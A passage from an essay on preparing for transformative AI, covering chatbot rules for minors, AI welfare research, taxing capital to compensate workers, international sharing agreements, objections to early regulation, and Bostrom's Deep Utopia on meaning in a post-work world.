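From January 2027, New York will also bar chatbots from presenting themselves to minors as alive or capable of human emotions, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). This is sensible protection against manipulation by present systems, but it would also prevent a machine that did have feelings from telling children so. There is still little research on whether AI can have feelings. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* (2026), a newsletter about digital minds, reports on a few conferences and on efforts by the group Eleos to study AI welfare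 empirically.

### Sharing wealth when labour earns little

If machines do nearly all the work, most income will go to the owners of machines and land. Far fewer people own substantial capital than earn a wage, and those who start with none could no longer work their way up. Hanson predicts the same for humans in an economy of uploads.

Suppose workers now receive two-thirds of a country's income. AI then makes the country five times as rich, but the workers' share falls to 5%. Their total income drops by more than 60%, while the owners' income rises about 14-fold. A tax of only 9% on the owners' income would make up everything the workers had lost. Rich countries already levy higher taxes than that, so the country could easily afford to protect its workers. Whether it would do so depends on how much influence workers still had once nobody needed their labour.

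The problem is harder between countries. A government can tax its own companies, but a poor country with few data centres would have little to tax and would depend on foreigners' generosity. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that if growth keeps accelerating, a country with a small head start pulls further ahead, even if every country follows the same growth path.

By the end of 2026, governments had not decided how to share the gains from automation, and much less had happened on this problem than on weapons or AI personhood. In March of that year, Forethought released a discussion with the economist Phil Trammell about whether automation will cause runaway inequality.

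### What can wait for superhuman AI

If superhuman AI would solve a problem easily, people who work on it now may be wasting their time. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that work on some problems should wait. They would prepare early for a problem if it will arrive before AI can solve it, or if the chance to deal with it will disappear before then. They would also work now to make sure that useful AI advice arrives sooner, reaches more people and doesn't just flatter whoever asks for it.

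One problem that can mostly wait is machines that build objects atom by atom. They could make excellent medicines or terrible weapons, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them late in the period of rapid progress. By then AI should be far better at working out how to regulate them than anyone is today, and waiting rules out few options. A few experts should still follow the subject in case the machines arrive early.

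Countries need to agree on how to divide wealth and power before anyone knows who will win. Suppose the value of resources to a government grows with their square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much. If everything is worth 1, a country with a 20% chance of winning it all has an expected value of 0.2, whereas a guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45. Its rival, with an 80% chance, also does better with a guaranteed four-fifths, which is worth about 0.89 instead of 0.8. Both should therefore agree to share. Once the rival has won, it can have everything and no longer gains by sharing.

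AI could still work out the details later, such as the best tax or the fairest formula. But the promise has to be made first, and the winner must be unable to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this is very difficult, though they hope AI will help to verify and enforce agreements.

### Objections to preparing now

One objection is that the list is too speculative to act on. Forethought's own concession that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main problems supports this. Forethought replies that much of the preparation costs little, and compares waiting to trying to buy home insurance once smoke comes under the door. This reply is strongest for general measures, such as teaching officials to use AI or ensuring that no one person controls an army. It is weaker for detailed plans, most of which would probably address the wrong problem. The careers organisation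 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power as the second most important problem, but this is weaker support than it seems, because Forethought says its own research was one of the main influences on that ranking.

Early rules could also make mistakes permanent. The last major space treaty has been in force, almost unchanged, for nearly sixty years, and a bad law on digital minds could last as long. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest temporary rules, or rules that take effect only after an agreed event, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. They also prefer rules that keep options open. For example, a temporary ban on sending probes to other stars would sacrifice almost nothing, whereas without one the first probes to arrive might claim those stars for good. Waiting also has risks, because companies and armies are already setting habits that later lawmakers will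 find hard to change.

AI is already harming people, and many critics would deal with that first, as legislators largely do. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, with a shift towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. A parent whose child has harmed himself after talking to a chatbot has a stronger claim on a legislature's time than an uploaded mind that doesn't exist. But some measures, including liability for AI companies and limits on autonomous weapons, help with both present harms and later problems. The rest of the preparation is mostly research, which takes little away from present victims.

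Slow legislatures also need an early start. In 2026, after several years of attempts, Rhode Island approved a commission to study cryptocurrency. Its final report is due in January 2028. When asked whether state government can keep up with technology, a senator who sponsored the commission said, "if we think we're going to keep pace, we're going to fail" (Providence Business News, *What Rhode Island lawmakers did*, 2026). He recommended putting safeguards in place rather than trying to stay ahead of the technology.

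### Whether life would be worth living

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if they solved all these problems. In most older utopias, people still have work to do and society just handles its problems better, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains. Bostrom imagines a world where human effort isn't needed for anything. Tiny robots keep your muscles fit while you sleep, and an AI can put a new language directly into your brain, so you don't need to exercise to get fit or study to learn.

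Bostrom thinks losing paid work is the easier problem. Schools could prepare children for a life of friendship, art, sport and conversation instead of a job. According to Hammerton's review, also called *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom offers two main answers to the deeper problem. Life could contain so much pleasure and beauty that it would be worth living even with less meaning, and AI could set people challenges that fully use their improved abilities. Bostrom also suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for a meaningful life, even one that produces nothing. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something, so people whose efforts were unnecessary would lack something important.

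Hammerton finds the discussion rewarding but incomplete, because Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning or defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals. A reviewer quoted in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias complains that, after a long build-up, Bostrom runs out of time and leaves the main question unanswered.

Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still enjoy chess because they want to play well themselves. Some of what people do for each other is also hard to hand over to machines. If your friend is ill and wants you to visit, a more entertaining robot is no substitute. These activities would not satisfy everyone, and a surgeon who lived to save lives might never find anything as good if AI took over her work. But her patients would be well, and people could choose to keep some work for themselves if they still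 controlled their future.
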